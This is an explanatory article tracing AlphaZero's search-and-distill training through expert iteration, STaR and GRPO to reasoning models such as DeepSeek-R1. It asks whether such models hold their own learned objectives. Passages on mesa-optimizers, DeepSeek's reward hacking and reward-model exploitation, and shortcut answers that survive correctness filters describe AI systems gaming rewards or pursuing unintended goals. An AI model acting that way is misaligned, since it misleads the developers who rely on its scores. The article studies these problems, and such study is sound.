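# What AlphaZero, Expert Iteration and Self-Taught Reasoning Show About Objectives in Reasoning Models

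## How AlphaZero combines a trained network with a search

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by combining a neural network with a search. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, introduced it in December 2017. Given a position, the network predicts the best move and the final result. The search uses these predictions to try out hundreds of continuations, and compares the available moves by how well their continuations score. The network then trains on the search results, which improves the next search, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

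AI safety researchers often use AlphaZero as an example when they discuss what AI systems aim at, because its parts are easy to tell apart. One part proposes moves and another scores them, so anyone who wants to know what the program is aiming at can look at the score.

It is much harder to tell what objective, if any, a reasoning model has. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct outcomes, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They descend from systems that trained on their own successful solutions, a method that has a lot in common with AlphaZero's. But they have no separate program that compares options and no separate network that scores them, so any objective would be somewhere in the trained weights rather than written down by anyone. Whether they have one matters for safety because a system that picks actions by a score will keep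 picking high-scoring actions in situations its designers never considered, where the score may be a poor guide.

AlphaZero grew out of DeepMind's work on Go. The first AlphaGo learned from the games of human experts and beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started from random moves, learned only by playing itself, and after three days of training won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied almost the same algorithm to chess and shogi. The resulting program, AlphaZero, lost none of its 100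 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, has beaten newer versions of Stockfish in major tournaments, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

### The network's two outputs

AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a score, called the reward. AlphaZero's reward comes once, at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy is a trained mapping from a situation to probabilities over actions, so AlphaZero's policy assigns a probability to each move in a position. A value function is a trained estimate of the reward that will eventually follow from a situation. A value of 0.9 means that the player to move will almost certainly win, and a value near 0 means that the game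 could go either way or is heading for a draw.

AlphaZero's network computes both at once:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here *s* is the position, *θ* stands for the network's weights, *p* is the list of move probabilities and *v* is the value. One shared body processes the board, and two small output layers, called heads, turn the result into *p* and *v*. The raw policy uses *p* alone, always making the most probable move, and plays decently. The full program instead feeds *p* and *v* into a search.

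### One move, step by step

Search, in general, means generating several candidate actions or plans, scoring them, and choosing by the scores. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures. The current position is the root, each branch is a move, and each node is the position that the move leads to. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the program keeps a small record:

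- *P(s,a)*, the prior, which is the probability that the policy gave the move
- *N(s,a)*, the number of times the search has followed the move
- *Q(s,a)*, the average score of everything the search has found beneath it

The tree grows by simulations. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 of them for every move it played.

Each simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every position it follows the move that the PUCT rule picks (the letters stand for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees"):

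$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits to all moves}}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

The first term favours moves that have scored well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and shrinks as that move is visited more. Its numerator includes the square root of the total visits to all moves from that position, so a neglected move's bonus slowly grows as the search visits other moves. The constant *c* sets the weight of exploration relative to score. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, sets it to 1.5 for a small modern system of the same design.

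The walk ends when it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds the position and runs the network on it once. Every legal move from there gets a fresh record with zero visits, an average score of 0 and the network's probability as its prior. (Some later systems start unvisited moves elsewhere. Braun's, for one, uses a reduced version of the parent position's value.)

The program then scores the new position. It normally uses *v*, the network's own estimate, but if the game has ended, it uses the actual result instead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela also scores checkmates, stalemates and draws exactly, by rule. In the middle of a chess game, few simulations reach a checkmate, so nearly all the scores in the tree come from the value head.

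The program then backs the score up along the path to the root, adding one visit to each move and including the new score in that move's average. The score's sign flips at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Conventional chess programs instead compute a minimax, which assumes that each side always plays the reply with the best score, so the error from a single badly misjudged position can reach the root. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree.

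After the last simulation, the program chooses a move by visit counts. In a match it plays the move with the most visits. In training it often samples a move in proportion to the visits, so that the games vary. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, so that the search occasionally tries moves that look unpromising. Visit counts are more reliable than average scores because a move with only two visits can have a high average by luck, while a move gets hundreds of visits only if its score stays high as the search continues.

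In Braun's chess example, the policy puts a high probability on a move that wins a pawn. After a few simulations, the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average value drops, and the remaining visits shift towards a safer move.

### A worked example with two moves

Suppose that a position offers only two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0.4. Move B has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.7. The policy therefore gives the higher prior to the move that the evaluator rates lower. Suppose also that *c* is 1, that unvisited moves start at 0, and, for simplicity, that every simulation through a move returns the value given above for that move. The two moves tie on the first simulation, and the tie goes to A because it has the higher prior.

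The first ten simulations all go to A. After nine of them, A scores 0.4 + 0.8 × 3/10 = 0.64, and B, still unvisited, scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.60. After ten, A has fallen to 0.630 and B has risen to 0.632, so the eleventh simulation goes to B. Because it returns 0.7, the next fourteen go to B as well.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
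| 50 | 16 | 34 | 32% |
| 800 | 73 | 727 | 9% |

The policy started at 80% for A, and the search ends at 9%. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives a neat account of where these numbers come from. The visit shares closely follow the distribution *y* that maximizes

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y)$$

The first part is the average score a player would get by choosing moves with probabilities *y*. The second is a penalty for straying from the prior *P*, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. The penalty's weight, λ, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. In the example, λ falls from 0.14 after 50 simulations to 0.035 after 800. Solving for *y* gives A a share of 32% after 50 simulations and 9% after 800, which agrees with the counts in the table.

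A short search thus stays close to the policy's first guess, while a long search relies more on the scores. If the value head overrates B, extra simulations that keep returning the same inflated 0.7 only reinforce the mistake. A real search can correct it because deeper simulations reach new positions, which changes the average scores.

A very short search can produce a worse policy than the one it started from. In the example, stopping after ten simulations would have given 100% for A. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy when the search doesn't visit every move at the root. The paper proposes a different way of sampling moves, which helps most when simulations are few.

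### Training the network on the search

A finished self-play game leaves behind a list of positions. Each comes with the visit shares π that the search produced there and the result *z* that the game eventually had for the player to move. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c_{\text{reg}}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value head to predict the game's result. A single result is a crude label, since every position in a won game counts as +1 for the winner, even those where the winner was in trouble. Over millions of games, however, the best guess for a type of position is its average result, which the value head learns to approximate.

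The second term trains the policy to match the visit shares, which are 9% for A and 91% for B in the example above. This term is 1.48 at the policy's old probabilities of 80% and 20%, and it reaches its minimum of 0.31 when the policy's probabilities equal the visit shares. The third term keeps the weights small.

The policy's target records only what the search did and contains no reward. Wins and losses shape that target indirectly, through the value head that scored the positions and through the few simulations that reached the end of a game. They also affect the body that the policy and value heads share. Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower or stronger process is called distillation, and here that process is the search.

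In both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the network's weights stay fixed while a search runs. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe training in rounds. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, while a newer network trains on recent games. The newer network replaces the best one only if it wins more than 55% of a 400-game match. AlphaZero dropped the match and kept updating one network, with new games using the latest weights. Because the value function doesn't change during a search, any errors in it are still there at the end, although the search may have worked around them.

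The general form of this loop is called expert iteration. Search finds better choices than the policy makes alone, the policy learns to imitate those choices, and the next search starts from the improved policy.

### How much the search adds

Search still improves AlphaZero's play at the end of training, even though the policy learns to imitate the search. Researchers have measured this improvement with Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of the time.

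For Go, Silver and colleagues rated the full AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and its raw policy at 3,055. For chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included several versions of AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search. Braun tested the same trained network at several search budgets, which gives the most fine-grained comparison.

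| System | Raw policy | Value head only | With search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 (5 seconds a move) | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Braun's system (chess) | 1,658 | – | 2,456 (100 simulations) to 3,251 (100,000) | Braun |

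The ratings come from different pools of opponents, so only comparisons within a source mean much, but the gaps are large. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points implies that the raw policy would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, if the Elo formula holds at such a distance. In Braun's tests, the first 100 simulations add about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 137.

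A value function only scores positions, so a player using the "value head only" method has to score the position after each legal move and choose the move that leads to the best one. Ruoss and colleagues count this as play without search, but it already compares options by a score, one move deep. This comparison adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

The raw policy is still strong, and much of what the search works out ends up in it. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's policy was rated within 90 Elo points of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran a full search on 176 graphics processors.

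*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of how actions change the situation and searches inside that model instead of using programmed rules as AlphaZero does. MuZero's search treats finished positions like any others, so every score it compares is a prediction by the network.

### Direct and amortized optimization

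AlphaZero uses two methods to choose moves, which can be described as direct and amortized optimization. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, borrows these terms from statistics. Direct optimization finds a good answer to the case at hand by scoring and comparing options. Amortized optimization learns a function from many solved cases, then uses it to answer a new case without comparing options.

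A navigation app that compares forty routes to the airport is optimizing directly, while a taxi driver who has made the trip a thousand times and turns left without comparing routes is using an amortized solution. The term is borrowed loosely from accounting. Solving the earlier cases takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over every later use, and each use takes little. Amos (2022) notes in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that amortized methods can run many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch, because they exploit what similar problems have in common.

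Tree search is the essay's classic case of direct optimization. The program builds a new tree for each decision, and more computing time produces a better answer. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that as the number of simulations goes to infinity, this style of search converges on the game's minimax value, which is the result under perfect play by both sides. The raw policy is amortized. It maps a position to move probabilities in one pass through the network, and more time doesn't change its answer. AlphaZero as a whole is a hybrid in which the amortized parts guide the search and score the positions it reaches, then learn from the search's results.

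Conjecture argues that the two kinds of system raise different safety concerns. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things unlike anything it has done before in pursuit of a high score, so its safety depends almost entirely on having the right score. An amortized system repeats and generalizes the behaviour in its training data. How it acts in unfamiliar situations depends on how the network generalizes, so the choice of data matters too. Conjecture expects amortized systems to be safer overall. The contrast seems sound for purely direct or purely amortized systems, but it is less clear for AlphaZero, because its direct search relies on scores from the value head, which are themselves amortized. In unfamiliar positions, the value head's errors can mislead the search.

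### Optimizers, mesa-optimizers and the open question

The most influential vocabulary for objectives inside trained systems comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Good results alone don't satisfy this definition. In the paper's example, a person has optimized a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, and it does so very reliably, but the cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search and represents no objective.

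The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer that searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select a model the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected reward. The trained model may sometimes be an optimizer too, because searching internally was a good way to do well on the task. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", as a counterpart to "meta". The objective of its search is the mesa-objective.

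The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training. Nobody specifies it, and it can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things would earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

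AlphaZero clearly contains an optimizer in this sense. Its tree search examines possible moves to find ones with high scores, which can be inspected. That doesn't make AlphaZero a mesa-optimizer, because training didn't produce the search. Programmers wrote the simulation loop, the PUCT rule and the instruction to choose moves by visit count before the network had learned anything. Hubinger and colleagues likewise describe AlphaZero as a case of people explicitly building an optimizer, with "hard-coded" tree search and learned heuristics. They also suggest that building search in by hand may reduce the need for a network to develop its own. To show that AlphaZero also involved mesa-optimization, someone would have to find a second search, produced by training, inside the network.

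People disagree about whether AlphaZero's objective is the reward or the learned estimate of it. Programmers defined what counts as a win, but the value head that scores most positions is learned in training. The classification is the same either way, because a programmed search that uses a learned score is still programmed.

Suppose a policy is trained until it can do without a search program what a weaker policy needed one to do. The policy may still be fully amortized, meaning that it outputs the moves a search would have chosen without scoring or comparing any options. Or training may have produced a search inside the network, in which case the policy has its own objective, which no programmer chose and which may not match the reward. Conjecture describes mesa-optimization in the same terms, as amortized training that creates a direct optimizer inside the learned function.

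Reasoning models are in roughly this position. Their training rewards correct outcomes, and they work through long problems without a programmed search or a separate value function to guide them. Does a policy trained to stand in for search acquire an objective of its own, and if so, where in the system would that objective be?

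## From distilled search to models trained on their own solutions

The line of systems leading to reasoning models begins with the loop of search and imitation that trains AlphaZero. Later systems kept the imitation but replaced the search with simpler methods, until no search program was left.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed this loop independently of the AlphaGo Zero team in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and named it expert iteration. They compare it to how slow analysis gradually trains a person's quick intuition. A neural network, the apprentice, supplies the intuition, and a tree search, the expert, supplies the analysis. The apprentice plays the training games alone, which is faster than using the full search to play them, as AlphaZero does. The expert then searches from just one position per game.

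The test case was Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite edges of a hexagonal grid with an unbroken chain of stones. The experiments, on a 9×9 board, measure the effects of imitation and improved search separately. The first expert was a plain MCTS with no network, running 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 of its moves, the apprentice played about as well as the expert, winning 87 of 162 games against it without searching. Putting the apprentice inside the search gave a player that beat the plain search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

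A network trained to imitate a search can learn something about how the moves scored, as well as which move the search chose. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict only the chosen move and another to match the whole distribution of visits. Their error rates in predicting the chosen move were similar, at 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are about equally good, the search splits its visits between them, so the network is penalized little for confusing them and training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

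The final program beat MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. It won 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

Expert iteration doesn't need a learned value function. In the early rounds on Hex, each simulation continued with random moves until one side won, so the search scored moves by real wins and losses, though from very poor play. Adding a value network later made the program substantially stronger.

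### STaR and the use of known answers

A language model is also a policy. Given a question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by choosing hundreds or thousands of tokens in a row. By 2022 researchers knew that language models solved more problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, but teaching them to do so required people to write large collections of worked solutions.

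Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), let the model write the solutions itself. The method starts with a pretrained model, about ten worked examples, and a large set of questions with known answers but no reasoning. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question. The method discards every response whose answer is wrong and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The improved model then writes the next round of responses, but each round of training starts again from the original pretrained model to limit overfitting.

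On its own, this loop stalls, because a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training set. STaR therefore goes back to the failed questions and supplies the correct answer as a hint. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The hint gives the answer, "grocery cart", so the model only has to explain why a cart fits. If the explanation ends in the right answer, it goes into the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

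The base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five answer options each, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

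On CommonsenseQA, STaR came within half a point of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The hints helped there but made little difference on GSM8K.

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration and treat the check against the known answer as a form of expert feedback. But the check uses only the final answers, never improves, and can't supply a better step the way a tree search supplies a better move. All the improvement comes from selecting among solutions the model could already write, with or without a hint. The method therefore needs a fairly capable model to begin with. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, couldn't start improving this way even on arithmetic.

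STaR also trains the model to imitate much more on the basis of each judgment than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero's search gives the policy a separate target for each move. In STaR, if the final answer is correct, the model is trained on the whole rationale, including any mistakes and irrelevant remarks.

### Policy gradients

STaR is close to an older family of reinforcement learning methods called policy gradients. Let *x* be a question, *y* a complete response (reasoning and answer together), and *r(y)* its reward. Training tries to raise the average reward *J*, and the direction in which to change the policy's weights is

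$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would make response *y* more likely. Training samples some responses, computes this change for each, and applies it in proportion to the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong responses have no effect and only correct ones are reinforced. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this is STaR's filter. STaR only approximates the formula, since it takes many training steps on each batch and mostly samples the model's most probable response.

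The same policy-gradient update that trains a policy across all games can also serve as search when it adapts the policy to a single game. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) removed the tree from expert iteration. For each move in Hex, their program simulated continuations, scored the positions they reached with a value network, and used policy gradients to adjust a temporary copy of the policy to the game in progress. At 800 simulations per move, this method was on average about 20 Elo points weaker than MCTS and about 65 points stronger than simulations with a fixed policy. A program trained with this method beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273.

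In practice, the formula above is very noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward. Responses that beat the baseline become more likely and the others become less likely, so the model now learns from wrong answers too. The baseline traditionally comes from a value function. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was the usual method for training language models with reinforcement learning, trains a second network as the value function.

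### GRPO and DeepSeek-R1

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Each response *i* gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87, because a rare success on a hard question counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Under GRPO, as under STaR, the model therefore learns nothing from questions it never solves.

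The full objective adds two safeguards:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *ρ* is the probability of the response under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to change this ratio further once it has moved far enough in the favoured direction. The last term penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually an earlier version of the same model.

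The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used GRPO to train the best-documented early reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and used no worked solutions. For each question, it wrote 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit that later doubled. Simple rules checked whether each response followed the required format and whether its final answer matched the known one or, for programming questions, its program passed the tests. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

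The responses also grew much longer, and the model started to check its work and try other approaches, although no rule directly rewarded these behaviors. DeepSeek's researchers call this "self-evolution". The term can lead readers to conclusions about what happens inside the network that the training results don't support. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, calls such conclusions premature in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

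DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a value network. Training one takes a lot of memory and computation, and the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. A reasoning model often writes something and reverses it a thousand tokens later. A chess position may be hard to judge, but it contains everything that matters for the rest of the game. In a comparison on maths problems, PPO at its usual setting did much worse than GRPO, but it nearly caught up after careful tuning. The best setting used the value network only as a baseline and took the rest of the learning signal from the final reward.

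The released model, R1, went through more stages. DeepSeek took R1-Zero's correct and readable responses, had another model and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the base model on them. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek ran a stage much like STaR. It sampled many responses, kept the good ones, and trained on about 800,000 examples, including non-reasoning tasks. The last stage added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes the order of the stages to the same concern, arguing that learned rewards become usable only after the model's reasoning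 is well established.

### DeepSeek's attempt to copy AlphaZero

DeepSeek tried to build something closer to AlphaZero by applying expert iteration to text. Its researchers had the model divide answers into smaller steps, used a pretrained value model to guide MCTS over those steps, and trained both the policy and the value model on the solutions that the search found.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains why tree search guided by a value model didn't scale. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, whereas text can continue in exponentially many ways. The researchers capped how far each node could expand, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guided every step of the search, so the training loop could improve only if the value model did, and training it to make fine distinctions proved very hard.

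Another failed attempt used process reward models, which score each reasoning step rather than only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model. These reward models were good at picking the best of several finished responses, but in large-scale training their benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

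The researchers explicitly decline to conclude that either method can't work, and that caution was reasonable. *DeepSearch* (2025) used MCTS to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary training had stopped improving the model because it kept exploring the same kinds of solution, and tree search made it explore more widely. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best at the time for its size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. DeepSeek's base model is more than 400 times larger, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that tree search can help train reasoning models but isn't necessary, whereas AlphaZero's training depends on it.

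Policy gradients prevailed here, which is a little surprising because in the 2017 Hex experiments, expert iteration learned stronger policies, and learned them faster, than a policy gradient method without search. One likely reason is that a large pretrained model already writes a correct solution some of the time, so training has successes to reinforce. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their responses grew longer.

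### Search and training as reweighting

AlphaZero's search and the training of reasoning models are mathematically similar, although the procedures look very different. Both take a prior distribution over options and shift probability towards those with higher scores.

For the penalized maximization that a tree search's visit shares approximate, *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* also gives the solution in closed form:

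$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where *P* is the policy's prior, *Q* the average score, *λ* the weight of the penalty, and *α* a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A move gets a larger share if the policy favoured it or if its score is high.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the quantity to maximize is the average reward minus β·KL(π, π_ref). Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

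$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

where *μ* is the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for π gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the reward serves as the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if that meant writing the same text every time. They conclude that reward maximization is the wrong way to think about this kind of training. The formula holds whatever the reward measures. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026)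 derives the same optimum for rewards based on human preferences and on correctness.

The two formulas differ because they measure the distance from the prior in opposite directions. In the earlier example with two moves, A had a prior of 80% and a score of 0.4, while B had a prior of 20% and a score of 0.7. After 50 simulations, the search formula gives A a share of 32%, and the exponential formula with the same penalty weight gives it 31%. After 800 simulations, the search formula still gives A 9%, while the exponential formula gives it less than 0.1%, so AlphaZero's search is slower to shift away from a move with a high prior when another move scores better.

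A bigger difference lies in what gets the score. The search scores individual moves in the position at hand, every time the program has to choose. The reward in reinforcement learning scores complete responses, and only during training. Still, the optimum has consequences for each individual step. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that the penalty is very small. The optimal policy is then the reference policy restricted to its correct responses. If *s* is the question plus the text so far and *a* is a possible next step, Bayes' rule gives

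$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\;\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s,a)}{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s)}$$

where the probabilities of being correct assume that the reference model finishes the response. Say that the reference model opens with either of two approaches, each half of the time, and that they lead to a correct answer in 30% and 10% of cases. The optimal policy uses them 75% and 25% of the time.

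The fraction in this formula compares the prospects of the available steps, as AlphaZero's value function does, but the training procedure never has to compute it. The better approach appears three times as often as the other among the correct responses, and a network can learn to reproduce that proportion without estimating either approach's chance of success. It could also learn to estimate those chances and choose accordingly. Both would produce the same 75% and 25%, so we can't tell from the formula which one a trained network does.

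The formula also describes a target that real training never quite reaches. With *β* set to 0.001, as in DeepSeek's training, the optimal policy would put practically all its probability on correct responses wherever the reference model can produce any. GRPO's rescaling of rewards also changes the objective slightly. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so each stretch of training reweighted the result of the last one, similar to expert iteration.

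### What a filter on answers lets through

A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model reached the answer through good reasoning or some other way. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses to a set of questions. In 150, valid reasoning leads to the right answer. In 50, the model gets the right answer through a shortcut, such as picking the option that shares the most words with the question. The other 800 are wrong.

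| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer by valid reasoning | 15% | 75% |
| Right answer by a shortcut | 5% | 25% |
| Wrong answer | 80% | 0% |

The filter increases the shares of valid responses and shortcuts by the same factor of five. The model originally used the shortcut in one response out of twenty, but now a quarter of the training set uses it. The exponential formula also preserves the ratio of valid responses to shortcuts, since both receive the same reward.

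Repeating the filter removes shortcuts that often fail on new questions but entrenches those that reliably work. Suppose the model now tries valid reasoning on 75% of questions, with a 90% success rate, and the shortcut on the other 25%. If the shortcut succeeds 25% of the time, it makes up only 8% of the next training set, and its share keeps shrinking in later rounds. If it always succeeds, its share rises to 27%.

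In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the optimistic case. In their simplest model, a problem has two reasoning steps with two options each. A response with a wrong first step can reach the right answer only if a second mistake cancels the first. If the model starts out getting each step right 60% of the time, 31% of the first training set contains faulty reasoning. That share falls to 16% in the next round and 4% in the one after. The full theorem covers any number of steps, provided the model does better than chance on all of them, or on all but one. Experiments with GPT-2 and two other small models on simple tasks showed the same decline.

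The theorem assumes that each problem has one correct path and that wrong steps lead to the right answer only by luck. So it doesn't cover shortcuts that reliably give the right answer, which are more worrying for anyone who wants to know what objective a model has learned.

The problem also occurs in practice. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right about 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that only asserted that the correct option fitted the question. When they sampled more varied responses, more right answers came with bad reasoning, and on arithmetic the model's written steps eventually became nonsense. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

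AlphaZero is less exposed to this problem. It is rewarded only for winning, and any trick that reliably wins chess games is a good way to play chess, whereas a trick for reliably answering exam questions correctly may be useless outside the exam.

### Repeating the cycle across model generations

In January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1, some observers argued that reasoning models were repeating AlphaZero's rise. They saw o1 mainly as a way to produce training data. Whenever it solves a problem after a long and messy trace, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. That model then reaches the answer more directly and can use long traces of its own to solve harder problems. The long trace acts as the search, and the next model acts as the policy that learns from it. If the comparison holds,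 later models should need little time or computation to answer questions that once required long traces, just as AlphaZero's raw policy came to play well without any search.

OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to settle whether it worked this way, but DeepSeek's results give the idea some support. R1-Zero's filtered responses helped to train R1, and R1's responses then trained several smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. Imitating a stronger process evidently works for reasoning, as it did for Hex. However, the smaller model learned from a much larger one, whereas AlphaZero's network improves by learning from a search built around itself. The result shows that reasoning ability passes easily from large models to small ones, but not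 that each generation of a model can train a better one.

The comparison with AlphaZero is limited because the problems and scores come from different sources. Self-play gives AlphaZero an endless supply of new positions at the right level of difficulty, and the rules of the game determine every result. DeepSeek had to collect about 80,000 reasoning problems with checkable answers, and it left out mathematical proofs because it could not grade them reliably. Formal proof languages help with mathematics because a computer can check every step, but there is no equivalent for a business plan or a historical argument.

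AlphaZero's search can also improve on the policy during a game, before the result is known. A language model that writes a longer trace has no separate search to help it. The longer trace may lead it to a better answer or away from a good one, and in training only a check against the answer key can distinguish the two.

The systems differ most in how much of this machinery they still use after training. AlphaZero and the Hex program still search and score moves when they play. A reasoning model doesn't need an outside procedure to compare its options, and normally runs without one, though people can add one. For example, taking the most common of many answers raised R1's score on AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%.

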